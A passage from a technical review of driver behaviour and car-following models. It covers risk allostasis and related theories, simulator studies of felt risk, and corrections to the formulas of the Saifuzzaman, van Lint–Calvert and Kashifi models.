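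The better fit is evidence for the prospect-theory function as a description of these trajectories. It is weaker evidence that drivers are loss averse, because the function's shape may improve the fit for other reasons. A separate weight for losses also makes the function more flexible, and more flexible functions tend to fit better whether or not their psychological assumptions are right. The likelihood-ratio test in *Advanced Calibration of Car-following Models* accounts for the number of parameters. A useful comparison would fix loss aversion at 1, refit the other parameters and check how much worse the predictions become for drivers not used in the fit. The calculations above suggest that the predictions would hardly change.

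### Data that would separate the parameters

The time horizon and speed uncertainty are the easiest pair to separate. The recordings should include many approaches to slower vehicles, such as at the back of a queue or after another car cuts in, with gaps measured to well under a metre. A radar sensor like the one on Kesting and Treiber's recording car measures the gap directly. Researchers could also ask drivers to estimate the speed of the car ahead and, more importantly, to say how sure they are, because the speed-uncertainty parameter represents the driver's own sense of uncertainty.

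The length of the recording matters most for estimating the correlation time and the rationality coefficient. An hour of following contains 180 periods of 20 s, compared with two or three in a typical crossing of the I-80 site. With recordings that long, researchers could compare the size and persistence of the simulated and recorded deviations without requiring them to happen at the same moments. If they had several journeys by the same person, they could also fit the parameters to one journey and predict the next.

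Separating loss aversion, crash cost and probability weighting requires situations in which only one of them changes. Ordinary traffic provides a few natural contrasts, such as car drivers following trucks rather than cars, but this one changes more than the crash cost. *Perception and decision making in vehicle following*, a thesis that used trajectories from the same stretch of I-80, estimated risk aversion, the perceived severity of a crash and how accurately drivers perceive their time headway. It found that drivers perceive a crash as more severe when they follow a different type of vehicle from their own, but also that they judge their time headway less accurately and less steadily behind a truck than behind a car.

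A driving simulator gives the researcher more control. Reddy and Hoogendoorn (2026), in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, used one to calibrate models of people driving among automated vehicles. A similar experiment could pay participants according to their journey time and change one condition at a time:

- To test loss aversion, offer some participants a bonus for each second saved and others a larger initial payment with a deduction for each second lost, so that the final amounts are identical. Only a driver who counts gains and losses separately should behave differently.
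- To test the cost of a crash, change the fine for a collision and leave the traffic as it was.
- To test probability weighting, keep the fine fixed and have the leader brake hard once in 20 encounters for some participants and once in 200 for others, after telling them the odds.

Crash weights estimated from an experiment that fines drivers for crashing would not carry over to real roads, because a fine does not reproduce the fear of injury. The crash probabilities in the experiment would also be far higher than those on real roads. Estimating how drivers respond to realistic probabilities would require recordings of near-misses from a very large number of ordinary journeys, with enough driving by each person to show how the same driver behaves when the risk is low.

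## Testing whether drivers maintain a target level of risk

Drivers in the prospect-theory model estimate the chance of a crash and weigh it against a gain in speed. In risk allostasis theory, drivers need no such estimate because they only try to keep the risk they feel within a preferred range. A simulated driver could therefore have a target level of risk instead of a weight for crashes. This would be realistic only if real drivers have such a target and act to maintain it, and psychologists have disagreed about that since the 1970s.

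### From accident risk to felt risk

Homeostasis means keeping a system stable by holding some quantity constant, as the body does with its temperature. In Gerald Wilde's 1976 risk homeostasis theory, that quantity is the risk of an accident. Drivers set a target by weighing the advantages and disadvantages of risky behaviour against those of safer behaviour, and they adjust their driving whenever the risk they perceive differs from the target. If engineers widened a road, drivers would use up the extra safety, for example by going faster. Wilde concluded that such improvements would not make roads safer unless people's targets changed. Lewis-Evans (2012), in *Testing models of driver behaviour*, points out that many improvements, including better car design, clearly have made roads safer. Drivers often adapt to changes in the road, but seldom enough to cancel the benefit.

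Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala had proposed a different account in 1974. According to their zero-risk theory, drivers normally feel no risk. They learn safety margins, such as the time it would take to hit the car ahead or drift out of the lane, and stay within them mostly by habit. Motives such as being late or enjoying speed push them to go faster. They feel risk only when they breach a margin, and then act to get rid of the feeling unless they have a reason to put up with it. In Summala's later multiple comfort zone model, other unpleasant feelings can also warn drivers that they have breached a margin.

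Ray Fuller's theory of task-difficulty homeostasis, from the early 2000s, explains the difficulty of driving in terms of task demand and driver capability. Task demand is the minimum ability needed to keep control of the vehicle. It depends on the road, the weather, other road users, the vehicle, and the driver's own speed and position. Capability is what the driver can manage at that moment. It depends on basic characteristics such as reaction time, and on training and experience, and is reduced by temporary states such as tiredness or drunkenness. Driving becomes more difficult as demand approaches capability. If demand exceeds capability, the driver loses control and either crashes or has a lucky escape.

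Fuller proposed that drivers keep the difficulty of driving within a preferred range, mainly by changing speed. A wet bend raises demand and a sleepless night lowers the driver's capability, so either should make the driver slow down. In this version, felt risk was only a warning that difficulty was near the top of the range.

In 2008, Fuller revised the theory and renamed it risk allostasis theory. In the revised version, drivers continuously monitor felt risk as an indication of how difficult the driving is. Allostasis means achieving stability through change, and the preferred range of felt risk can change. A driver who is late may accept more risk than usual, and one who feels unwell may accept less. Unlike Wilde's target, the range does not refer to the probability of an accident, so a driver can be within it while doing something statistically dangerous.

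The theories make these predictions about a wider road and a phone call:

| Theory | Engineers widen the road | The driver takes a phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Risk homeostasis | Speeds up until accident risk returns to the target | Slows down, if aware that the call makes an accident more likely |
| Zero-risk theory | May speed up if there is a motive, because the margins are now larger | Keeps to the usual speed unless a margin is breached |
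| Task-difficulty homeostasis | Speeds up if driving has become too easy | Slows down or ends the call if driving has become too difficult |
| Risk allostasis | Speeds up if felt risk falls below the preferred range | Slows down or ends the call if felt risk rises above the preferred range |

All four theories can explain why drivers go faster on a wider road, so observing this does little to distinguish them. Testing a stronger car body would be more informative, because it makes crashes less harmful without making driving easier. Wilde's drivers should drive faster if they know about the stronger body, while drivers who regulate difficulty should not change their speed. The phone call is also a useful test, because only zero-risk theory predicts that drivers will carry on as usual while the driving feels harder.

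### The video experiment behind risk allostasis

Fuller made felt risk central largely because of one experiment he ran with McHugh and Pender. Participants watched videos of a residential street, a rural road and a dual carriageway. The researchers digitally altered the footage to show each road at speeds rising in steps of 5 mph. After each clip, participants rated how difficult it would be to drive at that speed and how much risk they would feel. They also estimated how many times they would lose control or crash if they drove the road at that speed every day for two months.

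Ratings of difficulty and felt risk both rose in an almost straight line with speed, which accounted for 98% of the variation. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.81. Fuller and colleagues had expected difficulty to rise steadily, but they had expected felt risk to stay low until some threshold. Only the estimated number of crashes followed that second pattern, staying near zero at low speeds and then rising. The researchers concluded that felt risk could give drivers continuous feedback about difficulty.

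Kinnear, Stradling and McVey repeated the experiment in 2008 with learners, inexperienced drivers and experienced drivers. Felt risk and difficulty rose steadily with speed in all three groups. This time the crash estimates had no threshold either, perhaps because the question was about other drivers like the participant, and people tend to think others are more likely to crash than they are themselves.

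The figure of 98% almost certainly describes average ratings, not those of individuals. If each person's ratings of difficulty and risk had both followed speed that closely, the correlation between the two would have been at least 0.96. Averages can also hide thresholds. If each participant's rating jumped from 1 to 7 at a personal threshold speed, and these thresholds were spread evenly between 20 and 100 mph, the average rating would rise in a straight line over that range even though no one's rating rose gradually. The video results are therefore weaker evidence of a continuous signal in each driver than they first appear.

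### Speed and following distance in a simulator

Lewis-Evans and Rothengatter ran a similar test in a driving simulator in 2009. Forty-seven students drove on a residential street at fixed speeds from 20 to 100 km/h and on a dual carriageway at 80 to 160 km/h. They experienced the speeds in random order, once as observers and once while steering, with the speedometer covered. They rated difficulty, felt risk and effort from 1 to 7, where a felt risk of 1 meant "no risk". They also rated how typical each speed was of their own driving.

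The next table gives the share of the variation in individual ratings that speed explained when the students were steering:

| | Street, 20–40 km/h | Street, 50 km/h and above | Dual carriageway, 80–100 km/h | Dual carriageway, 110 km/h and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0% | 48% | 0% | 32% |
| Felt risk | 0% | 51% | 0% | 34% |
| Effort | 1% | 43% | 0% | 30% |
| How typical the speed was | 21% | 40% | 9% | 15% |

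At the lower speeds, average ratings of felt risk stayed between 1 and 2 and did not change with speed. When the students could choose their own speed, they averaged 58 km/h on the street and 117 km/h on the dual carriageway, close to where the ratings began to climb. The highest speeds at which they said they could keep control averaged 73 and 141 km/h, so most of them were keeping some capability in reserve.

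Lewis-Evans and Rothengatter then rearranged the ratings around each student's own chosen speed, which reduces the problem of averaging over people with different thresholds. On the dual carriageway, felt risk was again flat below the chosen speed and rose above it. On the street, felt risk also increased a little with speed below the chosen speed. Speed explained 7% of the variation in felt risk there, compared with 25% above the chosen speed.

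The random order of speeds might explain why these results differ from those of the video experiments, where the speeds increased from clip to clip. But Fuller told Lewis-Evans that other orders had produced the same straight lines in the original study. The simulator also gave participants sound and a wider view of the road, which may have improved their sense of speed.

In 2010, Lewis-Evans, de Waard and Brookhuis had 40 drivers follow a car travelling at 50 km/h in a simulator that held the time gap at values between 0.5 and 4 s. Ratings of risk, difficulty and effort were low and nearly constant at the longer gaps, and began to rise as the gap shortened to about 2 s. When participants drove on their usual side of the road, the time gap explained 3% of the variation in felt risk at gaps of 2.5 s or more and 33% at gaps of 2 s or less.

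The results did not differ significantly between the 23 drivers who had driven at least 10,000 km and the 17 who had driven less. This does not rule out an effect of learning, because even the least experienced participant had already driven 300 km. Lewis-Evans suggests that people in their first lessons may feel risk almost constantly and lose the feeling as they gain confidence. In that case, drivers would acquire a threshold with experience, perhaps before they are good at spotting hazards.

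The participants also chose their own time gap after being told to follow as closely as was comfortable. They averaged 1.78 s on the usual side of the road and 1.67 s on the other. Those who chose shorter gaps reported feeling more risk, with correlations of −0.43 to −0.49. This result fits the idea of a personal target risk better than the rest of the experiment does. If everyone had kept a gap just long enough to avoid feeling any risk, those who chose short gaps should have reported about the same risk as those who chose long ones. However, some people may have followed more closely than they normally would because of the instruction, so the correlation could partly reflect how literally they took it.

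### A threshold or a smooth curve

Felt risk could also rise along a smooth curve. Suppose a person's rating is 1 plus an amount proportional to the fourth power of speed, reaching 7 at 100 km/h. It would increase by only 0.14 of a point between 20 and 40 km/h, but by 5.2 points between 60 and 100 km/h. On a scale that accepts only whole numbers, this would look much like a threshold. Lewis-Evans and colleagues fitted separate straight lines to the low and high ranges, which shows that the slope changes but not that it changes suddenly. Comparing how well a bent line and a smooth curve fit each driver's ratings would be a better test.

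A finer scale might also pick up feelings that a seven-point scale misses. In *What You May Not See Might Slow You Down Anyway*, a later experiment by the same group, 85 participants drove at whatever speed they found comfortable and rated their felt risk on a more detailed scale. Their ratings averaged 30.5 to 34.9, between "a little risk" and "some risk". It therefore seems doubtful that drivers feel strictly zero risk, at least in that setting. But the participants were also doing a memory task with images, which may have made the drive feel riskier, and rating risk may make people notice feelings they would otherwise have ignored.

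In *Dynamic measurements of speed and risk perception during driving*, participants rated risk continuously, rather than at the end of a drive, while watching videos of driving on a track. Their ratings were highest on bends, with other cars ahead, when the gap to the car in front was shrinking, or during overtaking. They were lowest mostly on clear, straight sections. The peaks in rated risk were widely scattered along the track, while the peaks in speed came at similar points. Felt risk therefore depends on much more than speed. The simulator tests mostly used empty roads or a car ahead that never braked, so they left out many of the situations that make people feel at risk.

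The shape of the curve matters because drivers can regulate only what they can detect. Keeping felt risk within a range takes less information than holding it at a single target value, since the driver has to notice only when it crosses one of the edges. A threshold at the top of the range would be enough to make a driver slow down. Risk allostasis has more difficulty explaining why a driver would speed up at the bottom of the range, because if felt risk is equally low at 20 and 40 km/h, it cannot prompt a driver at 20 km/h to go faster.

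The students' ratings of how typical a speed was rose as the speed approached the one they would choose, and fell beyond it. A driver could therefore speed up on an easy road because the current speed feels unusually slow, without wanting more risk. Being in a hurry or bored would have the same effect. These ratings are the strongest evidence from the simulator against a target risk with a lower limit, although asking people how typical a speed is comes close to asking what speed they would choose.

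### Driving with a second task

In 2011, Lewis-Evans, de Waard and Brookhuis tested the effect of distraction. Fifty-three students began each trial at their preferred speed on a winding rural road. The simulator then raised or lowered their speed by up to 30 km/h, or left it unchanged, and they had to hold the resulting speed for a minute with the speedometer covered. They did this once while only driving and once while also listening to numbers 1.8 s apart and adding each number to the one before.

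Without the arithmetic, felt risk at or below the preferred speed did not differ significantly from felt risk during normal driving. At 10 km/h or more above the preferred speed, it was 1.4 to 2.9 points higher. The arithmetic raised felt risk by 1.3 to 1.7 points at the preferred speed and below. Driving 30 km/h below the preferred speed with the arithmetic seemed more difficult than driving 10 km/h above it without the arithmetic.

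Drivers who maintain a target risk should have slowed down to compensate. When the students were trying to hold a speed 20 or 30 km/h below their preferred one, they drove significantly faster with the arithmetic than without it. They slowed significantly only when trying to drive 30 km/h above their preferred speed. Lewis-Evans argues that holding an unusual speed takes attention, so drivers distracted by the arithmetic drifted back towards their normal speed out of habit, which would explain the changes in both directions.

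However, the students were not free to choose their speed. Someone who has agreed to hold 50 km/h may tolerate extra felt risk for a minute because the experimenter asked. The result shows that felt risk can rise while a driver speeds up, but not what the same driver would do on an ordinary journey. Recarte and Nunes (2002) found a similar pattern, in which mental tasks made drivers speed up if they were going more slowly than they would have chosen, but otherwise made no difference to their speed. The lack of change in the other drivers is hard to reconcile with risk allostasis, because a distracted driver at a normal speed should slow down if the distraction raises felt risk above the preferred range.

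After each trial, the students drove at a comfortable speed again. They drove faster than before if they had just had to drive fast, and more slowly if they had just had to drive slowly, but they reported the same felt risk as at the start. A driver who aims for a certain feeling would behave this way if a few minutes at high speed had made all speeds feel slower. A driver guided by habit would do the same if the habit is to restore a familiar impression of speed.

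### Risk that drivers do not notice

In 2011, Fuller responded to the threshold results by arguing that drivers keep felt risk within an acceptable range but are often not conscious of the feeling that guides them, because they usually avoid danger in good time. On this view, a rating of "no risk" means only that the driver was not aware of feeling any.

The reply draws on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, according to which bodily reactions learned from past experience can steer decisions before a person is aware of them. In the best-known experiment, people chose cards from four decks, two of which lost money in the long run. Their skin conductance, a measure of arousal, began to rise before they picked from a bad deck, and did so before they could say which decks were bad. Other researchers have disputed whether these reactions guided the choices.

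Lewis-Evans, who favours the threshold theories, objects that a feeling is by definition something a person feels, and that Fuller had earlier treated felt risk and experienced risk as the same thing. The more important problem is that Fuller's case for continuous monitoring rested on ratings that people gave consciously. If a rating of "no risk" is not evidence about the signal that guides a driver, then a steadily rising rating is not good evidence about it either.

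According to Lewis-Evans, constant monitoring would also waste energy, and Damasio's bodily reactions occur only when something triggers them. The energy argument is not convincing by itself. A driver's brain could track danger constantly but produce a feeling only when needed, just as a thermostat measures the temperature all the time but switches the heating on only when the room gets too cold. But constant tracking is also compatible with zero-risk theory, in which drivers constantly keep track of distances and times. The remaining disagreement is whether the brain combines this information into a single level of risk and tries to keep it within a range.

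Risk that drivers don't notice is hard to measure. In 1964, D. H. Taylor recorded skin responses in people driving on the road and concluded that drivers kept their anxiety at a fairly constant level. This idea influenced both Wilde and Fuller. But skin responses also increase with physical effort, and many of the places where Taylor's drivers reacted most also required a lot of steering and braking.

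*What You May Not See Might Slow You Down Anyway* tried to influence drivers without their knowledge by showing them disturbing or neutral pictures very briefly, hidden between other images. The disturbing pictures had no overall effect on felt risk, but women drove more slowly when shown them. The pictures had no clear effect on men, possibly because the group of men was much smaller. The experiment supports Fuller's claim that emotion can affect speed without a conscious feeling of risk. It does not specifically support a target level of risk, since the pictures could equally have triggered an occasional warning.

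### Whether a movable target can be wrong

Risk allostasis can explain a driver slowing down in fog as a response to higher felt risk. It can also explain a driver who doesn't slow down, because being late may have raised the driver's preferred range of risk, or the range may already have been wide enough to include the risk felt in fog. Fuller did not specify how wide the range is or exactly how motives shift it. Prospect theory has the same weakness when a modeller can choose the reference point after seeing what the driver did.

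Broughton and colleagues (2009) used task-difficulty homeostasis to predict that motorcyclists would speed less than car drivers in towns, because motorcyclists dislike braking and other drivers often fail to see them. Motorcyclists' own reports agreed with the prediction, but roadside measurements in the United Kingdom showed that they broke urban speed limits about as often as car drivers and more often exceeded them by a wide margin. The researchers questioned how officials had collected the speed data and suggested that riders' personalities might differ. Either explanation may be right, but a prediction gives a theory little support if the theory's supporters can explain away its failure so easily.

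Risk allostasis is still testable despite this objection because, under the theory, felt risk causes drivers to change speed, and this change brings felt risk back into the target range. An experimenter can therefore measure the range first, then vary the difficulty of the driving task while holding the driver's motives steady.

Suppose a driver makes several ordinary journeys at freely chosen speeds and reports a felt risk of between 20 and 35 on a 100-point scale. The experimenter then adds mental arithmetic, pays the driver the same whatever the arrival time and leaves the choice of speed open. If felt risk rises to 50, the theory predicts that the driver will slow down, leave a longer gap or neglect the arithmetic until felt risk falls to 35 or below. It would be strong evidence against the theory if most drivers did none of these things and felt risk stayed at 50. The 2011 experiment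 was close to this test but did not let drivers slow down.

The lower edge needs a separate test. If the same driver maintains a minimum level of risk, they should speed up on a wide, empty road where felt risk falls to 10, even with nothing to gain by arriving sooner. Boredom could also make drivers speed up, so some should be given an interesting radio programme. If those drivers stay at the lower speed and are content with a felt risk of 10, they are avoiding excessive risk but not maintaining a minimum.

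A target range that moves can also be tested. If a driver in a hurry accepts a felt risk of 30 to 50 on one road, the same range should predict the speed that driver settles at on a different road with the same deadline. If each road requires a new range, the supposed target only redescribes the speed the driver chose.

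## Turning a target risk into a car-following rule

Risk allostasis theory describes a feeling, so a modeller who wants to simulate a driver with it needs a formula for how difficult or risky a situation is and a rule for how the driver responds. Saifuzzaman (2016), in *Incorporating risk taking and driver errors in car-following models*, used a formula that first appeared in a 2015 paper with Zheng, Haque and Washington. It represents task demand as the speed $v$ divided by the gap $s$, because driving becomes more demanding as speed rises and as the gap shrinks. It represents capability as 1 divided by the desired time gap $T$, on the assumption that more capable drivers are content with shorter gaps.

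Difficulty is demand divided by capability, $vT/s$, which equals the driver's desired time gap divided by the actual time gap. A driver who wants a gap of 1.5 s and has 1.5 s faces a difficulty of 1. If another car cuts in and leaves only 0.75 s, the difficulty rises to 2.

The assumption about capability is convenient but doubtful. A nervous beginner and a cautious expert might both want a 2 s gap, and the formula would treat them as equally capable.

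### Scaling an existing model by task difficulty

The full formula adds two parameters:

$$D=\left[\frac{vT}{(1-\delta)\,s}\right]^{\gamma}$$

The risk parameter $\delta$ represents the extra risk a driver perceives from, for example, a phone call or tiredness. It is zero in normal driving and for a driver who thinks the phone call makes no difference. A value of 0.5 doubles the ratio in brackets, and a negative value describes a driver who underestimates the risk, perhaps after drinking. The sensitivity exponent $\gamma$ sets how steeply difficulty rises with the ratio.

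A distraction can also lengthen the driver's reaction time, which is a separate parameter, so a modeller can specify a driver who doesn't know their reactions have slowed.

Saifuzzaman builds difficulty into the IDM by multiplying the desired gap $s^*$ by it:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\,\bigl[\,1-(v/v_0)^4-(s^*D/s)^2\,\bigr]$$

A difficulty of 1 leaves the IDM unchanged, while a higher value makes the driver drop back. In steady traffic the driver settles at a gap of

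$$s=\left[\left(\frac{vT}{1-\delta}\right)^{\gamma}\frac{s_0+vT}{\sqrt{1-(v/v_0)^4}}\right]^{1/(\gamma+1)}$$

The normal IDM driver from the first section, who wants a time gap of 1.5 s, keeps a gap of 34.3 m at 20 m/s. In the new model, with a sensitivity exponent of 1 and no distraction, the gap shrinks to 32.1 m and the difficulty is 0.93. If the driver takes a phone call and the risk parameter rises to 0.4, the gap grows to 41.4 m.

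The model therefore reproduces the main effect of distraction that the theory predicts, but the driver compensates only partly. At 41.4 m the perceived difficulty is still 1.21, and the driver would have to drop back to 53.5 m to return it to 0.93. A larger sensitivity exponent brings the driver closer to full compensation but never reaches it. Saifuzzaman takes the varying difficulty in steady traffic as a sign that drivers accept a range of difficulty. But the model sets no limits on this range, so any difficulty at which the driver settles counts as acceptable.

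The program recalculates difficulty from the current speed and gap, so slowing down lowers it. Kashifi's objection that difficulty in this model is only a scaling factor, with no feedback from the driver's behaviour, is therefore not quite right. Kashifi also objects that multiplying by difficulty can produce unrealistic accelerations, and an example confirms this. If the same driver is travelling at 20 m/s, 15 m behind a vehicle at the same speed, the IDM gives braking of 5.2 m/s², while the scaled version gives 24 m/s². No car can brake that hard, so a program needs to cap the value.

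### A collision test that needs correcting

Saifuzzaman also added task difficulty to Gipps's 1981 model, in which drivers choose a speed from which they could still stop if the vehicle ahead braked. The modified model divides the driver's desired acceleration by task difficulty and multiplies the desired braking by it. To show that this model can produce crashes, Saifuzzaman simulated two cars travelling at 20 km/h, 10 m apart, with the leader braking at 4.5 m/s². The follower normally takes 2 s to react, and a phone call adds 0.3 s.

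The reported gaps match a calculation in which the leader stops after 1.2 s and then rolls backwards. The next table adds the gaps for a leader that stays where it stopped, and the follower's stopping distance if it brakes immediately at 4.5 m/s².

| Follower | Speed after one reaction time | Reported gap | Corrected gap | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gipps model | 12.6 km/h | 3.0 m | 4.4 m | 1.4 m |
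| Task difficulty, attentive | 19.1 km/h | 1.3 m | 2.6 m | 3.1 m |
| Task difficulty, on the phone and aware of the risk | 4.7 km/h | 3.0 m | 5.5 m | 0.2 m |
| Task difficulty, on the phone and unaware | 18.4 km/h | −1.4 m | 1.2 m | 2.9 m |

Saifuzzaman concludes that only the unaware driver crashes. With the corrected gaps, neither that driver nor the attentive one has hit the leader yet, but neither has room to stop. The attentive driver has too little room because the difficulty formula ignores closing speed. At 20 km/h with a 10 m gap, difficulty is only 0.56 for a driver who wants a time gap of 1 s, so the model weakens the driver's braking just as the leader stops. The example shows that the model can produce crashes, but not that distraction causes them.

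In a 2017 study, Saifuzzaman and the same colleagues calculated task difficulty for drivers recorded passing through seven stop-and-go waves on a Los Angeles freeway. Difficulty changed as the waves formed and grew. It was also related to hysteresis, in which drivers leaving a jam regain speed more slowly than they lost it. However, the researchers calculated difficulty from the drivers' own speeds and gaps, so the results show that time gaps change in a characteristic way as a wave grows, but not that a feeling of difficulty makes them change.

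### Overloaded drivers who misjudge the gap

A driver on the phone may misjudge a gap as well as choosing a longer one. van Lint and Calvert (2018), in *A generic multi-level framework for microscopic traffic simulation*, model these effects separately. An ordinary car-following model, in their case IDM+, controls the vehicle, while a second layer keeps track of the driver's mental load and changes what the first layer receives. Their example is a driver passing an accident on the opposite carriageway. At each time step, the program does the following:

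1. It adds up the demands on the driver. Car-following takes 50% of a standard driver's capacity at time gaps above 3 s, and up to 100% at very short ones. Looking at the accident takes up to another 80%.
2. It divides total demand by the driver's capacity to get task saturation.
3. It reduces the driver's awareness if saturation is above 0.8. Awareness falls steadily from 1 to 0.5 as saturation rises to 2.
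4. It turns the lost awareness into mistakes. The driver misjudges the gap and the speed difference by the same percentage, and reacts up to 1 s later than usual.
5. It makes the driver adapt, through a lower desired speed, a longer desired time gap or both. The change grows with the amount by which saturation exceeds 0.8.

Suppose following takes 80% of a driver's capacity and the accident takes another 80%. Saturation is then 1.6, so awareness falls by a third. A 30 m gap looks like 40 m to a driver who tends to overestimate distances and like 20 m to one who tends to underestimate them. Both drivers also react 0.67 s later. The overestimating driver may follow too closely while trying to be careful, which task difficulty alone cannot represent.

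This driver cannot adapt enough to bring demand within capacity. Following always takes at least 50% of capacity, so saturation beside the accident stays at 1.3 or more however far the driver drops back. In Fuller's theory, the driver could also reduce demand by looking away from the accident, but in this simulation location alone determines how much attention the accident takes.

van Lint and Calvert simulated a 3 km single-lane road with different combinations of misjudgement, delay and adaptation. Several combinations produced the same patterns of congestion. This makes the framework useful for comparing explanations, but it also means that a modeller who matches a real traffic jam has not discovered what was going on in the drivers' heads. The authors describe the shapes and values of their demand and awareness curves as arbitrary.

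Some of the printed formulas contain mistakes. The formula for car-following demand runs the wrong way between its two limits, and the speed difference has the wrong sign for the IDM+ formula. Any new program is therefore worth checking against the MATLAB code that van Lint and Calvert have published.

Other researchers at Delft have built on the framework. *A generic multi-level framework for microscopic traffic simulation with automated vehicles* (Calvert, van Arem and van Lint, 2020) extends it to mixed traffic. *A Systematic Implementation and Validation of Distractions in TCI Traffic Models*, a master's thesis, describes every distraction by its trigger, intensity and effect, so that modellers can treat different distractions the same way.

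### Kashifi's three regimes

Kashifi needs only one equation, which adds a third term to IDM+. The preprint dates from October 2025, and a journal version appeared in 2026. At each moment the driver uses whichever of three rules gives the lowest acceleration:

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=a\cdot\min\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4,\;\;1-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2,\;\;1-\frac{1}{1-\delta}\left(\frac{vT}{s}\right)^{\gamma}\right]$$

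The first two rules cover free driving and car-following, exactly as in IDM+. The third covers behaviour adaptation, in which the driver responds to task saturation. Task saturation is calculated as $vT/s$, the same ratio as Saifuzzaman's basic difficulty.

In this model, the risk sensitivity $\delta$ is a lasting trait of the driver, not a temporary effect of something like a phone call. It ranges from 0 to just below 1. Drivers with a higher $\delta$ slow down at a lower saturation. The smoothness parameter $\gamma$ sets how steeply the driver's response rises with saturation.

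For example, a driver is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m behind a vehicle moving at the same speed. The minimum gap is 2 m, the desired time gap is 1.2 s, the risk sensitivity is 0.6 and the smoothness is 3. The desired speed is 120 km/h and the maximum acceleration is 1 m/s².

| Rule | Calculation | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Free driving | 1 − (20/33.3)⁴ | +0.87 m/s² |
| Car-following | 1 − (26/30)² | +0.25 m/s² |
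| Behaviour adaptation | 1 − (24/30)³/0.4 | −0.28 m/s² |

The adaptation rule gives the lowest value, so the driver slows down. An IDM+ driver with the same desired time gap would speed up.

### The correct equilibrium speed

Setting the adaptation rule to zero for steady traffic gives

$$\left(\frac{vT}{s}\right)^{\gamma}=1-\delta\quad\Rightarrow\quad v=(1-\delta)^{1/\gamma}\,\frac{s}{T}$$

The driver's actual speed at a given gap is the lowest of the three rules' equilibrium speeds:

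$$v_e(s)=\min\left[v_0,\;\frac{s-s_0}{T},\;(1-\delta)^{1/\gamma}\,\frac{s}{T}\right]$$

The formula printed in Kashifi's preprint leaves out the power $1/\gamma$, so it is correct only when the smoothness is 1. At a gap of 30 m, the rule for following gives (30 − 2)/1.2 = 23.3 m/s. The adaptation rule with the power included gives 0.4^(1/3) × 30/1.2 = 18.4 m/s, while the printed formula gives 10 m/s. With vehicles 5 m long, these speeds correspond to flows of about 2,400, 1,890 and 1,030 vehicles per hour. Using the printed formula to predict road capacity would therefore badly underestimate it.

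The adaptation rule governs steady following whenever its equilibrium speed is the lower of the two, which means that

$$\delta>1-\left(1-\frac{s_0}{s}\right)^{\gamma}$$

At 30 m this requires a risk sensitivity above 0.19. The example driver, whose sensitivity is 0.6, is in the adaptation regime at every steady gap from 7.6 m up to 54 m, beyond which the desired speed governs instead. Kashifi uses a sensitivity of 0.2 to represent a risk-taker. With that value and a smoothness of 3, adaptation still governs steady gaps above about 28 m.

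"Adaptation" is therefore a misleading name for the third rule. Kashifi describes it as what drivers do when demand exceeds their capacity, but the driver in the example settles at a saturation of 0.74, with capacity to spare. The rule lengthens the time gap from 1.2 s to 1.63 s in ordinary traffic. One driver whose data Kashifi fitted spent most of a normal, undistracted drive under this rule. Kashifi suggests that this person may have felt slightly overwhelmed by driving itself. A simpler explanation is that the equation puts any driver with a high risk sensitivity under this rule.

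The equation also has no term for distraction. Kashifi illustrates the model with a driver who takes a phone call, becomes overloaded and drops back, but a call does not change the speed, the gap or the desired time gap in $vT/s$. To simulate the call, a modeller has to change the desired time gap or the risk sensitivity by hand when the phone rings, just as they would have to raise the risk parameter in Saifuzzaman's model.

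### Sudden braking and the smoothness parameter

The adaptation rule ignores closing speed, so the following rule has to handle most emergencies. If the vehicle ahead suddenly slows by 5 m/s while the example driver is settled at 18.4 m/s, the adaptation rule still gives zero acceleration. The following rule gives braking of 3.2 m/s², assuming a comfortable braking of 1.5 m/s². A simulation log would therefore show this driver as "adapting" in calm traffic and "following" in an emergency.

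Cut-ins cause the opposite problem. Suppose an automated vehicle pulls in 12 m ahead of a driver with the same parameters, with both travelling at 20 m/s. The following rule gives braking of 3.7 m/s², but saturation has jumped to 2 and the adaptation rule gives 19 m/s². Kashifi recognises the danger of harsh braking and derives an upper limit on risk sensitivity, but the printed limit contains an algebraic slip. The condition for keeping the adaptation rule within comfortable braking $b$ is

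$$\delta<1-\frac{(vT/s)^{\gamma}}{1+b/a}$$

No allowed risk sensitivity meets this condition after the cut-in, since even zero gives braking of 7 m/s². It is better to limit the adaptation rule to comfortable braking and leave harder braking to the car-following rule. Otherwise, testers might blame the automated vehicle for a pile-up behind a human driver who had stopped impossibly fast.

Kashifi describes the smoothness parameter in two incompatible ways. In one place a larger value makes braking more abrupt, and in another it makes braking smoother. The equation supports the first description. A driver who is slightly above the equilibrium speed brakes at about $a\gamma/v$ for each extra metre per second. The parameter also changes how closely the driver follows, as this table shows for a 30 m gap and a risk sensitivity of 0.6:

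| Smoothness | Equilibrium speed | Braking when 1 m/s too fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 m/s | 0.10 m/s² |
| 2 | 15.8 m/s | 0.13 m/s² |
| 3 | 18.4 m/s | 0.16 m/s² |
| 4 | 19.9 m/s | 0.20 m/s² |

If a modeller raises the smoothness parameter to make drivers react more firmly, the drivers will also follow more closely, unless the modeller also raises the risk sensitivity.

According to Kashifi, a smoothness above 1.5 guarantees that small disturbances die out as they pass from car to car in the adaptation regime. This conclusion comes from a formula with a wrong power of speed and a missing power of the gap. With both corrected, disturbances die out only if

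$$a\,\gamma\,s>2v^2$$

In the example, the left side is 90 and the right side is 678. A gentle fluctuation with a period of about 21 s would roughly double in size from one car to the next. Raising the maximum acceleration to 4 m/s², the highest value Kashifi allows in calibration, would not prevent this growth. The growth slows once closing speeds reach about 0.8 m/s, because the following rule then takes over and responds to the speed difference.

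Some growth in speed fluctuations is realistic, since they also grew along the real platoons that Zhou and colleagues reviewed. But in this model, risk-averse drivers can start stop-and-go waves because they respond to the gap and ignore how quickly it is closing, so a population of them will not necessarily calm traffic.

### From individual drivers to a traffic stream

The NET-RAT model (short for "non-equilibrium traffic model based on risk allostasis theory") applies the theory to traffic as a fluid. Mohammadian, Zheng and colleagues, in *Path-Conservative Central-Upwind Schemes for the Non-Conservative NET-RAT Traffic Flow Model*, summarise it and develop methods for solving its equations. They define perceived risk as the distance a vehicle needs to stop, divided by the gap available. For traffic at density $\rho$ and average speed $V$, with comfortable braking $b$, this is

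$$R=\frac{V^2/(2b)}{1/\rho-1/\rho_{jam}}$$

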